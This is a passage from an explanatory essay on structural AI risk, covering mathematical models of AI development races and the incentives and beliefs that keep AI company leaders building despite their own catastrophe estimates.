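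Several readers disagreed about the word "accident." Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" sounded more like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger called this a good point, but thought "accident" would lead people to ask developers to be more careful and to overlook the incentives that discourage care. Steven Byrnes wanted to keep a term for AI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on. He said newcomers tend to assume that somebody must have wanted that outcome.

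Much of this is an argument about connotations, but Krueger also identified a real gap. A developer may foresee a danger, hope to avoid it and accept it anyway for profit or a lead over rivals. Neither "accident" nor "misuse" describes this well. A structural account explains why the developer accepted the danger, but it does not settle who is to blame. A firm's directors can deserve blame for a reckless release even if other directors would have done the same.

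Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone had already tried to make the term less vague in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022). They recommend treating structure mainly as a perspective that can be applied to any risk. Nearly every AI risk, including those people class as accidents or misuse, has some structural causes. Anyone who treats "structural risks" as a separate category must therefore define it as risks in which these causes are especially important, and accept that its boundaries are vague.

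For the same reason, Clarke and Whittlestone think it makes little sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. Suppose a disaster happens only if a firm is in a hurry and an engineer overlooks a fault. Removing the hurry would prevent every such disaster, and so would an engineer who caught every fault. The risk is then 100 percent due to incentives and 100 percent due to error, so the shares add up to more than the whole. A better question is how much a change in incentives would reduce the risk compared with other measures. Krueger recommended their post as a primer, yet his claim that most existential risk is structural is the kind of statement they advise against.

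They do find two groups of risks worth naming. In the first, AI itself does harm because of incentives, as when competition leads a firm to release a system too early. In the second, AI contributes to a danger whose immediate cause may have nothing to do with AI, such as a nuclear war between governments that fear losing their missiles.

One of the two later commented on the post that even this sorting mostly adds confusion, and that it is enough to remember that harm can come from malice, incompetence, incentives or a mixture. The commenter also recommended the distinctions lawyers draw between intending a harm, knowing it will follow, knowing it might, failing to foresee it when one should have, and a true accident. These distinctions fill the gap Krueger identified and help to assign blame, but they describe one person's state of mind, so they do not explain why a whole industry might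 be reckless at the same time.

### Kilian's three classes

Kilian divides structural risks by what comes first in the chain of causes:

| Class | What comes first | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Antecedent structural causes | Existing norms and incentives | Developers' habit of sharing their work openly puts powerful models in the hands of hostile states |
| Antecedent AI system causes | A new AI capability | Algorithms that select content change what people believe and how they vote |
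| Deleterious feedback loops | Neither, because each drives the other | Distrust between the United States and China speeds up AI development, which increases distrust |

The first two classes are close to the two directions that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described, and Kilian says he builds on Clarke's version of them. His main addition is the third class, which the dispute over chip exports illustrates. China's policy of merging civilian and military research increased American distrust, and the United States restricted exports of advanced chips. In Kilian's account, the restrictions created a black market and accelerated China's chip industry. A policy meant to slow a rival can therefore strengthen the rivalry, and an analyst who studies each government separately may miss this effect.

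However, the classes overlap. Kilian writes that all structural risks involve feedback loops and that sorting them into classes is something of a chicken-and-egg problem. Some of his examples also need better evidence. He relies largely on what is "widely believed" when discussing the effect of algorithms on the Brexit referendum and the 2016 American election.

Whether a feedback loop is dangerous depends on its strength. Suppose that every extra dollar one country spends on AI leads its rival to spend *g* extra dollars, and that the first country responds in the same proportion. If *g* is less than 1, one extra dollar eventually produces total extra spending of

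1 + *g* + *g*² + … = 1/(1 − *g*).

The total is $2 if *g* is 0.5 and $10 if *g* is 0.9. If *g* is 1 or more, spending grows until something else stops it. Kilian's diagram of such loops shows whether each influence increases or decreases the next, but not by how much, so readers cannot tell from it which loops level off and which keep growing.

He also proposes an index of structural risk that would track how fast AI spreads, how far companies and armed forces adopt it, how governments respond and how much people depend on it. He acknowledges that the index would rely on indirect measures and expert judgement. Most of it would measure change rather than harm, so a country that adopted AI quickly and safely might still score badly on several parts.

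### Whether incentives are easier to predict than technology

David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, argued that people cannot reliably predict the risks of a new technology. Even Einstein saw no sign that nuclear energy would ever be obtainable. In *To understand the risks posed by AI, follow the money*, O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato (2024) largely accept Collingridge's argument, but they claim that one class of risk is generally knowable in advance, the risk that a company will profit from using AI in ways that harm society. If they are right, regulators could act on incentives without first settling what AI will be able to do.

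Their main evidence is their research on Amazon. Shoppers had learned to trust the products at the top of Amazon's search results and kept clicking there after advertisements took many of the top places. On average, the most-clicked advertised products were 17 percent more expensive and ranked 33 percent lower by Amazon's own measures of quality, price and popularity. In the last quarter of 2023, Amazon's online sales grew 9 percent from a year earlier, while its advertising sales grew 27 percent. Amazon replied that the research overstated limited data, that it labels advertisements clearly and that many of its advertising services do not appear in the store.

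The Amazon case shows that a profit motive can explain a decline in quality, but O'Reilly and his co-authors explained this decline after it had happened. Amazon wanted profit throughout, including when it attracted customers with good search results. By their account, its behaviour changed as growth slowed. To predict the change, an observer would have needed to know when growth would slow and how much customers would tolerate before they left. Someone who knows a firm's incentives can predict what it will be tempted to do, but rarely when it will do it or how much damage will follow.

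It can be unclear even whether competition raises or lowers investment in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyses a mathematical model of companies that build products on another firm's AI. In the model, competition generally leads these companies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. One possible reason is that a safer product takes customers from rivals, which helps the firm but not the industry. Knowing that these firms compete is therefore not enough to predict that they will neglect safety. They may still invest too little, though, because the most profitable level for the industry may be too low for everyone else.

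O'Reilly and his co-authors are more persuasive about remedies. They suggest requiring platforms to publish figures such as the number of advertisements users see. A regulator who saw that number rising could intervene without having predicted the year it would rise. An equivalent figure is harder to identify for a catastrophe that gives no gradual warning.

### What would make a structural claim false

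Structural claims can be stretched to fit any outcome. If a laboratory cuts its safety testing, a proponent can say that competition forced it to, and if the laboratory keeps testing, the proponent can say that the effect is still to come. To be testable, a claim has to specify the pressure, the people or firms under it, how they are expected to respond and by when.

Two kinds of evidence would count against a structural explanation. First, a firm might get more careful managers and become much safer for years without losing its position to a less careful rival, which would mean the managers mattered more than competitive pressure. Second, the pressure might change without affecting how firms behave. If a law made every laboratory wait six months before a release, and the laboratories still tested no more than before, haste was probably not what had kept them from testing more.

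*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that analysts need to show that competition reduces safety in the particular setting they are studying, because legal liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can all offset the pressure to hurry.

Researchers can test some structural claims in the laboratory. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people played a simplified race, choosing between safe and unsafe development. Participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. The analysis accounted for each person's general willingness to take risks, so the result is unlikely to mean only that bolder people fell behind. Finding that position made no difference would have counted against the structural explanation. The experiment cannot show that company directors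 would behave the same way, and being behind may affect people through frustration as well as incentives.

Gradual disempowerment is harder to test because it concerns whole societies over many years. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring labour's share of national income, the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and how complex laws have become. These figures could show whether human involvement is shrinking, but not whether people's interests suffer as a result, which is also part of the theory. The theory would be seriously weakened if AI did most of the work in several countries for decades while their governments stayed just as responsive to voters, or if firms that kept humans in charge held their market share against firms that did not.

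## Mathematical models of an AI race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes one of the earliest mathematical models of an AI race, and many later models extend or respond to it.

### How safe the leader can afford to be

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the other teams took.

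Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's safe success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, while one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. They assume that every team has the same enmity and maximises its expected value. They also assume that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

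Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, its rival can overtake only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *D*. Overtaking is therefore worth almost *s* − *D* to the rival. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, because the leader's AI succeeds with probability *s*. Overtaking does not pay if

*s* − *D* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

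The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, capped at 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the probability of disaster is 60 percent. The rival could win with a safety level just under 0.2, but letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the rival gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader chose complete safety, the rival could overtake with a safety level just under 0.8, which is worth more than the 0.5 it would get by losing. The leader would then drop some precautions to get back in front, and the two would keep undercutting each other until the leader reached 0.4. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.2, *D*/*e* is 1, so the leader can take every precaution and the probability of disaster is 0.

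The 60 percent risk is structural, since neither team wants a disaster or misjudges the danger. Both would prefer a race in which everyone took full precautions, because the leader would get 1 instead of 0.4 and its rival would get 0.5 instead of 0.2.

When the teams are exactly level (*D* = 0), the formula gives the strange result that neither team takes any precautions and disaster is certain, even if they dislike each other only slightly.

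### Why more information can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the risk when no one yet knows how large the lead will be. They assumed that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. When *μ* is high, capability matters more than precautions, so teams gain relatively little by cutting corners. The calculation covers three cases.

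If no team knows any capability, including its own, all *n* teams choose the same safety level. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *es*. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance at

*s* = *μ*/(*en*), or 1 if that is smaller.

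If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams therefore take fewer precautions than strong ones. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader follows the *D*/*e* rule, where *D* is its lead over the second-best team.

The paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | *μ* | *e* | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know their own | Teams know everyone's |
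|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0% | 4% | 27% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Risk is lowest when teams do not know where they stand, because a team that knows it is weak has a special reason to gamble. However, a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, which is unlikely when *μ* is high. When everyone's capability is public, danger arises whenever the top two teams are close, which happens more often than all the teams being weak. As *μ* grows, the risk falls roughly in proportion to 1/*μⁿ* if teams know only their own capability, but only in proportion to 1/*μ* if they know everyone's.

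Public information is sometimes safer than private information, though. In the third row of the table, where capability matters little and enmity is moderate, it lowers the risk from 78 to 67 percent.

More teams usually mean more danger, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and *μ* is high. In that case, adding teams makes a low-capability winner less likely, and the risk in the table falls slightly, from 5 percent with two teams to 4 percent with five. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, building trust between them and favouring research paths on which cutting corners gains little.

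### Adding luck

The certain disaster in a dead heat depends on an assumption that the smallest lead guarantees victory. Real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added it to a model of two states developing a dangerous military technology, such as advanced AI. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, the probability that state 1 wins is

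exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)].

The number *m* measures how decisive a lead is. When *m* is 0, each state is equally likely to win, whatever its lead. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong's. If two states are tied and one cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 62 percent when *m* is 5, and to 99 percent when *m* is 50.

Adding luck to the model changes the result for evenly matched states. A state that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *mε*/4, and winning instead of losing is worth *es*. The cut also lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/2, because the state would have won half the time anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = 2/(*em*), again up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5, the probability of disaster is 92 percent if *m* is 50, 20 percent if *m* is 5 and 0 if *m* is 4 or less.

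Luck also changes the effect of sharing information. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that when leads are not very decisive, making capabilities public is safer than keeping them private. States that learn they are far apart compete less, and those that learn they are close still gain little by cutting corners. In one of their illustrations, with an enmity of 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only when *m* is above about 6. It is still at least as safe for states to know no one's capabilities as to know only their own.

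They use the atomic bomb to illustrate decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would help. Physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments could forecast the remaining work much better. The United States then spent heavily to speed up the work, and went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller still worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. This fits the model, but the war had also become far more intense by then. Greater enmity would have had the same effect as greater decisiveness, so the two can't be separated using this case alone.

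### Penalties and rewards

Teams in Armstrong's model calculate their best choice once, while teams in an evolutionary model try a strategy and copy whoever does better. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) uses an evolutionary model to study what might make unsafe teams change their behavior.

Pairs of teams from a population of 100 race over many rounds for a large prize. Safe teams pay a cost each round and move at speed 1. Unsafe teams pay nothing and move at a higher speed, *v*, but lose everything with probability *p*. Teams that finish together share the prize.

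If the prize is large enough, the smaller earnings along the way hardly matter. Payoffs can be scaled so that two safe teams, which share the prize, each earn 1 per round from it. Two unsafe teams finish *v* times as fast, so each earns (1 − *p*)*v* per round on average. An unsafe team facing a safe one takes the whole prize and earns an average of 2(1 − *p*)*v* per round, while the safe team gets nothing.

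Safe development is better for the teams as a group if (1 − *p*)*v* is less than 1. Imitation favours it only if a safe team's total against both kinds of opponent, 1 + 0, exceeds an unsafe team's total, 3(1 − *p*)*v*. If unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast, these conditions divide the possible risks as follows:

| Risk to an unsafe team | Better for the teams as a group | What imitation favours |
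|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe development | Unsafe development |
| 33% to 78% | Safe development | Unsafe development |
| Above 78% | Safe development | Safe development |

Only the middle range needs a remedy. Han and colleagues tested penalties that safe teams impose on unsafe rivals, for example by reporting them or refusing to work with them. A penalty slows the rival but also slows the safe team somewhat. It generally reduced unsafe behaviour in the middle range, even when it slowed both teams equally. A penalty strong enough to stop both teams made safe behaviour the favoured outcome throughout that range.

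Rewards let a safe team speed up another safe team, perhaps by sharing staff or knowledge. They usually worked less well than penalties, because teams that accept help without giving any do better than those that give it. But unlike rewards, strong penalties could suppress unsafe development even when the risk was below 33 percent, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. They conclude that rewards are the safer choice while the risk is unknown, and that penalties may work better once it is clearly high.

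The argument about over-regulation depends on whom a disaster harms. In this model it harms only the team that took the risk, whereas in Armstrong's model it is the worst outcome for everyone. If a disaster also harms the public, safe development may be better for society at risks well below 33 percent, and a rule that looks excessive to the teams could be sensible. In addition, competitors impose the penalties and give the rewards in this model, so the results do not directly show how well government fines or subsidies would work.

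### Relaxing the other assumptions

#### A single winner

In Armstrong's model, losing teams never release anything dangerous, but in reality a team that is behind may still test its own system. Emery-Xu and colleagues extended their model so that the loser's precautions also affect the chance of disaster, and found that the race becomes more dangerous as this effect grows. Each state's precautions then partly protect its rival, so each has less reason to take them.

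Hostility can also change the effect of a large lead. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of when states deploy technologies before they know how to make them safe, found that a moderately hostile state that is behind holds back unless it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the same research found that a larger lead lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high. In Armstrong's model, by contrast, a larger lead never makes the leader less safe.

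#### A fixed trade between speed and safety

In Armstrong's model, each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by one unit. If it reduced speed by *a* units, the same derivation would give *s* = *D*/(*ae*). Halving *a* in the example with a 60 percent risk would raise the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8 and cut the risk to 20 percent. Safety methods that slow development less could therefore reduce the risk even if competition stayed just as intense.

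Some precautions might not slow development, or might even attract customers, as in the model of competing AI products in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. But later race models often hold safety progress fixed in a different way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that two identical rivals learn about safety at a constant rate that neither can change. It suggests a version in which each side chooses how much to spend on safety research, with diminishing returns.

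#### Known payoffs

The teams in the *D*/*e* derivation know each other's capability and enmity, but mistakes about a rival can increase the risk. If the leader in the example believed its rival's enmity was 1 when it was actually 0.5, it would choose a safety level of 0.2, and the risk would rise from 60 to 80 percent. A team that underestimated the danger itself could also take too few precautions.

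Emery-Xu and colleagues give an example of a mistaken belief about who is ahead. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up. When it learned of its mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

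#### No agreements

Teams in the basic model cannot make binding agreements, although Armstrong and colleagues mention that agreements could help. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds such an agreement, a windfall clause, to the version of the model in which every team's capability is public. Under the clause, firms promise in advance to share very large profits from AI.

Sharing the gains reduces the risk by making defeat less bad. Suppose the winner in the example must give its rival a benefit worth one-sixth of a success. Winning is then worth 0.83, and losing to a safe rival is worth 0.67. Losing is worth 80 percent as much as winning, as with an enmity of 0.2, so the leader chooses full safety and the risk drops from 60 percent to 0. Both teams do better than without the agreement. This assumes the rival trusts the promise, but a firm that had just built an extremely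 powerful AI might be hard to hold to it.

### Whether going faster is rational

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, doubts that the situation is an ordinary arms race, in which one side can pull ahead and win. In *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023), she argues that the winner of an AI race may be the AI. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she writes that going fast "is not clearly good, even selfishly". She admits that this is hard to get across because the people involved say they are racing and behave accordingly, but people can race even when it is against their own interests.

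Armstrong's model includes the danger to the winner, since a team that cuts its precautions may destroy what it hoped to gain. It leaves out the option of waiting or not building the AI, which Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, thinks people should at least consider. In the model, some team always wins, and a team that slows down makes it easier for another to overtake it.

An invented example shows when her objection holds. Two laboratories each choose to go slowly or fast. Enmity is 0.5, and a laboratory that goes fast always beats one that goes slowly. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of winning. The probability of disaster is 10 percent if both go slowly, and otherwise depends on how many go fast. The table shows what one laboratory can expect:

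| Risk if one / both go fast | Against a slow rival: slow / fast | Against a fast rival: slow / fast | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 30% | 0.675 / 0.80 | 0.40 / 0.525 | Go fast |
| 50% / 60% | 0.675 / 0.50 | 0.25 / 0.30 | Do what the rival does |
| 50% / 70% | 0.675 / 0.50 | 0.25 / 0.225 | Go slowly |

The usual race argument fits the first row, where each laboratory does better by going fast, but both end up worse off than if both had gone slowly. Grace's objection fits the last row completely and the middle row partly. In the middle row, a laboratory should hurry only if it expects its rival to hurry, so persuading each that the other will slow down could be enough to slow both. The argument that "if we slow down, they will get there first" is correct in the first two rows but wrong in the last, where coming second is bad, though less bad than racing.

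#### When restraint can sustain itself

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, modelled two firms that keep advancing until each decides to stop for good. Further progress by the leading firm risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If both firms stop, the risk ends and they keep earning money from what they have already built.

A firm that no longer has an active competitor should stop when the risk of going further outweighs the extra profit. For example, a month of progress that would raise all its future profits by 3 percent is not worthwhile if it carries a 4 percent risk of disaster. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither will go beyond this point, because either can stop there knowing that its rival will then prefer to stop too.

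Restraint is more fragile if firms are slow to learn what their rivals do or distrust each other. When a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a long delay, both may race until disaster is certain. The same happens if each thinks its rival is likely to be a fanatic who will never stop. Detecting a stop sooner usually helps, but it can also tempt a firm to wait for the other to stop first.

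In a second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let firms slow down, pause and start again. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is ahead of it. A firm's profits grow at a rate *α* with its own progress and shrink at a rate *β* with its rival's. If safety research moves at a fraction *g* of the firms' top speed, two levels of risk divide the outcomes:

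(1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*.

When risk is below the lower level, firms cannot sustain lasting restraint. Between the two levels, they can sustain either racing or restraint. Above the higher level, they cannot sustain constant racing, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two levels are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to *g* = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so firms will hold back at much lower levels of risk.

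Restraint is also harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest systems until release. In the middle range, if a firm can hide its systems for long enough, abandoning restraint becomes worthwhile because the firm can build a large lead before its rival can react.

These results are compatible with Armstrong's warning about information because they concern a different kind of information. In Armstrong's model, teams learn who is ahead, and a team that discovers a rival is close has a reason to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms also learn what their rival is doing, and can reward its restraint by showing restraint themselves. Publishing a laboratory's benchmark scores could therefore have a different effect from verifying that it has paused development.

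Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster matters to firms only because it ends their profits, so a risk too low to stop the firms may still be far too high for everyone else. They note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to society. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

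### How much the models can establish

None of these models uses numbers estimated from the decisions of actual AI laboratories. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) comes closer to real conditions. It calculates the pressure to race over a "calibrated takeoff period", meaning that the model's numbers are set to represent a period of rapid AI progress. It divides this pressure into the parts that come from discounting the future, ignoring the danger to others and competing for the prize. Calibration makes a model's inputs more realistic, but it doesn't test whether laboratories behave as the model predicts.

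Armstrong's formula would be hard to test because nobody can directly observe a laboratory's lead or its enmity on the model's scales. A safety level of 0.4 fits a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, or a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 1, and almost any other safety level would also fit some pair of values. Predictions about change are easier to test. For example, the formula predicts that two laboratories would become more careful if they merged their projects or agreed to share profits, provided nothing else changed.

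*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* used a laboratory race to test whether people respond to the incentives in a model. The Anh Han, the lead author of the 2020 paper on penalties and rewards, ran the experiment with Elias Fernández Domingos, and the results did not support their planned hypotheses. Participants behaved no more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The most reliable predictor was the opponent's previous choice, as participants tended to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so.

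The evidence that falling behind matters is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed analyses, the estimated effect of falling behind after both players had chosen safety was barely significant (*P* = 0.048) when the researchers accounted for first-round choices, and not significant (*P* = 0.11) when they did not. They examined these patterns only after the planned tests had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

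How players respond to their opponents also matters in the models. In Han's 2020 model, adding teams that copied their rival's last move did not make development safer. The analysis of the experiment used a revised model with two kinds of conditional player, one that starts safely and one that starts unsafely. With strong imitation and little random behaviour, safe starters do best when the maximum risk is 90 percent, and unsafe starters do best when it is 60 percent. The model fitted the participants' behaviour better when it allowed for much more randomness. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extended the game to more than two companies and found that leading AI language models followed more extreme policies than people did.

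Models are better for showing what follows from certain assumptions than for estimating how likely a disaster is. The 60 percent in Armstrong's example depends on a lead and a level of enmity chosen for illustration, so it is not a forecast. But the model proves that competition alone can make well-informed teams accept a risk that none of them wants. The later models add conditions under which the same teams would act more cautiously, such as precautions that are easy to take, a large role for luck, shared profits or a quick way to see that a rival has slowed down.

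## Why developers who warn of catastrophe keep building

In Armstrong's race model, well-informed teams accept a risk of disaster because they would rather win than lose. The leaders of real AI companies seem to do the same. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilisation at 10 to 25 percent. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, once put the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." The former head of OpenAI's superintelligence alignment team gave a range between 10 and 90 percent.

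Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, collect these statements and ask why the people who made them keep building AI. The essay accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they argue that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would kill everyone.

The structural answer is an argument in three steps:

1. Leaders of AI companies believe that the technology they are building could well cause a catastrophe.
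2. They keep building it.
3. They are therefore not acting out of ignorance, so their incentives must be the cause.

Amodei himself has described his industry in partly structural terms. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in a January 2026 essay he named AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments. Quartz noted that the "trap" in the essay was the trillions of dollars at stake in AI.

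The conclusion does not follow from the first two steps, because ignorance and incentives are not the only causes. A smoker can quote the odds of lung cancer correctly and still expect to escape it. Some people may also accept the risk because of what they value. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and someone who wants that badly enough might knowingly accept considerable danger. A few people in the field doubt that extinction would be so bad. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it matters if humans are not the final form of intelligent life.

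The first step is also less secure than it looks. The probabilities are guesses about different events, since Legg's covers only extinction and Amodei's covers any civilisation-scale disaster. And people can state a probability without expecting the event the way they expect rain.

### How much difference one company makes

Suppose a person gains *G* from working on advanced AI and would lose *L* in a catastrophe, and that their own work raises the probability of a catastrophe by *d*. If they consider only their own interests, they do better to continue when

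*G* > *d* × *L*.

This condition does not include the total probability of a catastrophe. If *L* is 1,000 times *G*, an engineer whose work adds 0.01 percentage points to the risk expects to lose only a tenth of what they gain, so they will continue whether the total risk is 10 percent or 50 percent. A chief executive whose company adds two percentage points expects to lose 20 times what they gain, and should stop.

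The structural argument is stronger for employees than for their bosses. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an OpenAI researcher who recognises the danger but reasons that OpenAI would carry on without them, and that Google would carry on without OpenAI. A chief executive can reason the same way only by assuming that rivals would fill the gap. Elon Musk, who once called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, said in June 2025 that he had dragged his feet on AI until he realised it was happening with or without him, and that he preferred to participate rather than watch.

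Amodei goes further and believes that *d* is negative for Anthropic, so that the world is safer with the company than without it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster depends on the choices of the people who build and govern AI, so building it is not like rolling dice with fixed odds. He thinks a careful company can use competition to spread good practices, which he calls a "race to the top". For example, when recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right about *d*, even someone who cared only about safety would keep building.

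But Amodei admits that a company at the front also accelerates the field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a bad trade-off. He argues that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to match its safety standards, which he thinks are woefully inadequate. Nobody can measure *d*, and anyone who wants to build AI has a motive to believe it is small or negative. The structural argument therefore depends on whether leaders judge their own influence accurately, which is a psychological question.

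### Yudkowsky and Soares's explanation

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that incentives are part of the explanation, but they think cynics overrate them. They put more weight on ordinary human failings, and their first examples are inventors who harmed themselves. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded. Thomas Midgley gave himself lead poisoning with the lead he insisted was safe. But Midgley denied the danger, while several AI leaders acknowledge it, so Yudkowsky and Soares need an explanation beyond self-deception about safety.

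#### Familiarity with extreme risk

One explanation Yudkowsky and Soares give is that AI researchers have grown used to extreme risk. Researchers casually trade estimates of the chance of doom, often 10 percent or more. Bridge engineers, by contrast, generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over 50 years. Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 percent is at least 10,000 times as high. Yudkowsky and Soares also think he shows scope neglect, or insensitivity to the size of a problem, when he presents this estimate as a 75 to 90 percent chance that everything goes fine.

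Habit is only one possible reason why AI developers keep building when bridge engineers would stop. The two cases also differ structurally. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, a government would close a bridge that had a 10 percent chance of killing someone. An engineer who refused to build such a bridge would also usually prevent the danger, because no rival would be building the same one.

Their example of anaesthetists is better evidence of habit. For more than two decades from the 1950s, anaesthesia killed between 1 and 10 of every 10,000 patients, despite extensive research into the problem. In the 1980s, a simple set of monitoring standards cut that rate by a factor of about 100. Anaesthetists had apparently compared their record with other medical risks and concluded that it was already good. The example shows that a profession can get used to a needless risk, but it doesn't show that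 AI researchers have done so.

#### Optimism

Yudkowsky and Soares also blame optimism. They compare AI leaders to a contractor who has never built a bridge, ignores engineers' letters about specific problems and estimates a 20 percent chance of running into obstacles. They say the companies cannot give even a mildly detailed plan for making superintelligence safe. In his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that he believes deeply in humanity's ability to prevail. Whether this hope is optimism bias or sound judgement depends on how dangerous AI is, which the two sides dispute.

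Optimists may also be more likely to become founders. Yudkowsky and Soares write that some people in 2015 thought superintelligence would be hard to make safe, and that none of them founded OpenAI. Suppose ten possible founders put the risk at 5 percent, 15 percent, 25 percent and so on up to 95 percent, an average of 50 percent. If only those with estimates below 30 percent are willing to start a company, the average among founders will be 15 percent. This would happen even if the average of all ten were right and none of them were especially prone to wishful thinking. Replacing one founder would make little difference, because the next would also come from the low end of the range.

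#### Beliefs without feeling

Part of Yudkowsky and Soares's explanation is that some leaders may not feel what they say they believe. Before OpenAI existed, Altman remarked that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody could say this while really imagining their friends' deaths. They call the absence of grief or horror a "missing mood", a term they borrow from the economist Bryan Caplan. They suspect that in 2015 a dramatic warning delivered with a joke made a speaker sound visionary and could attract tens of millions of dollars, while visibly alarmed people got puzzled looks. If so, incentives affected what leaders said about the risk as well as what they did about it.

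A group's calm prose is weak evidence of how frightened its members are, though, as a later dispute shows. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It began by saying that AI could create a dramatically better future but that this "is not guaranteed". Soares complained that nobody would introduce a dangerous bridge that way. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, replied that the letter was deliberately vague so that people with different views could sign it. Some signatories were much blunter when speaking for themselves. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, described the industry as locked in a deadly race.

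#### The appeal to China

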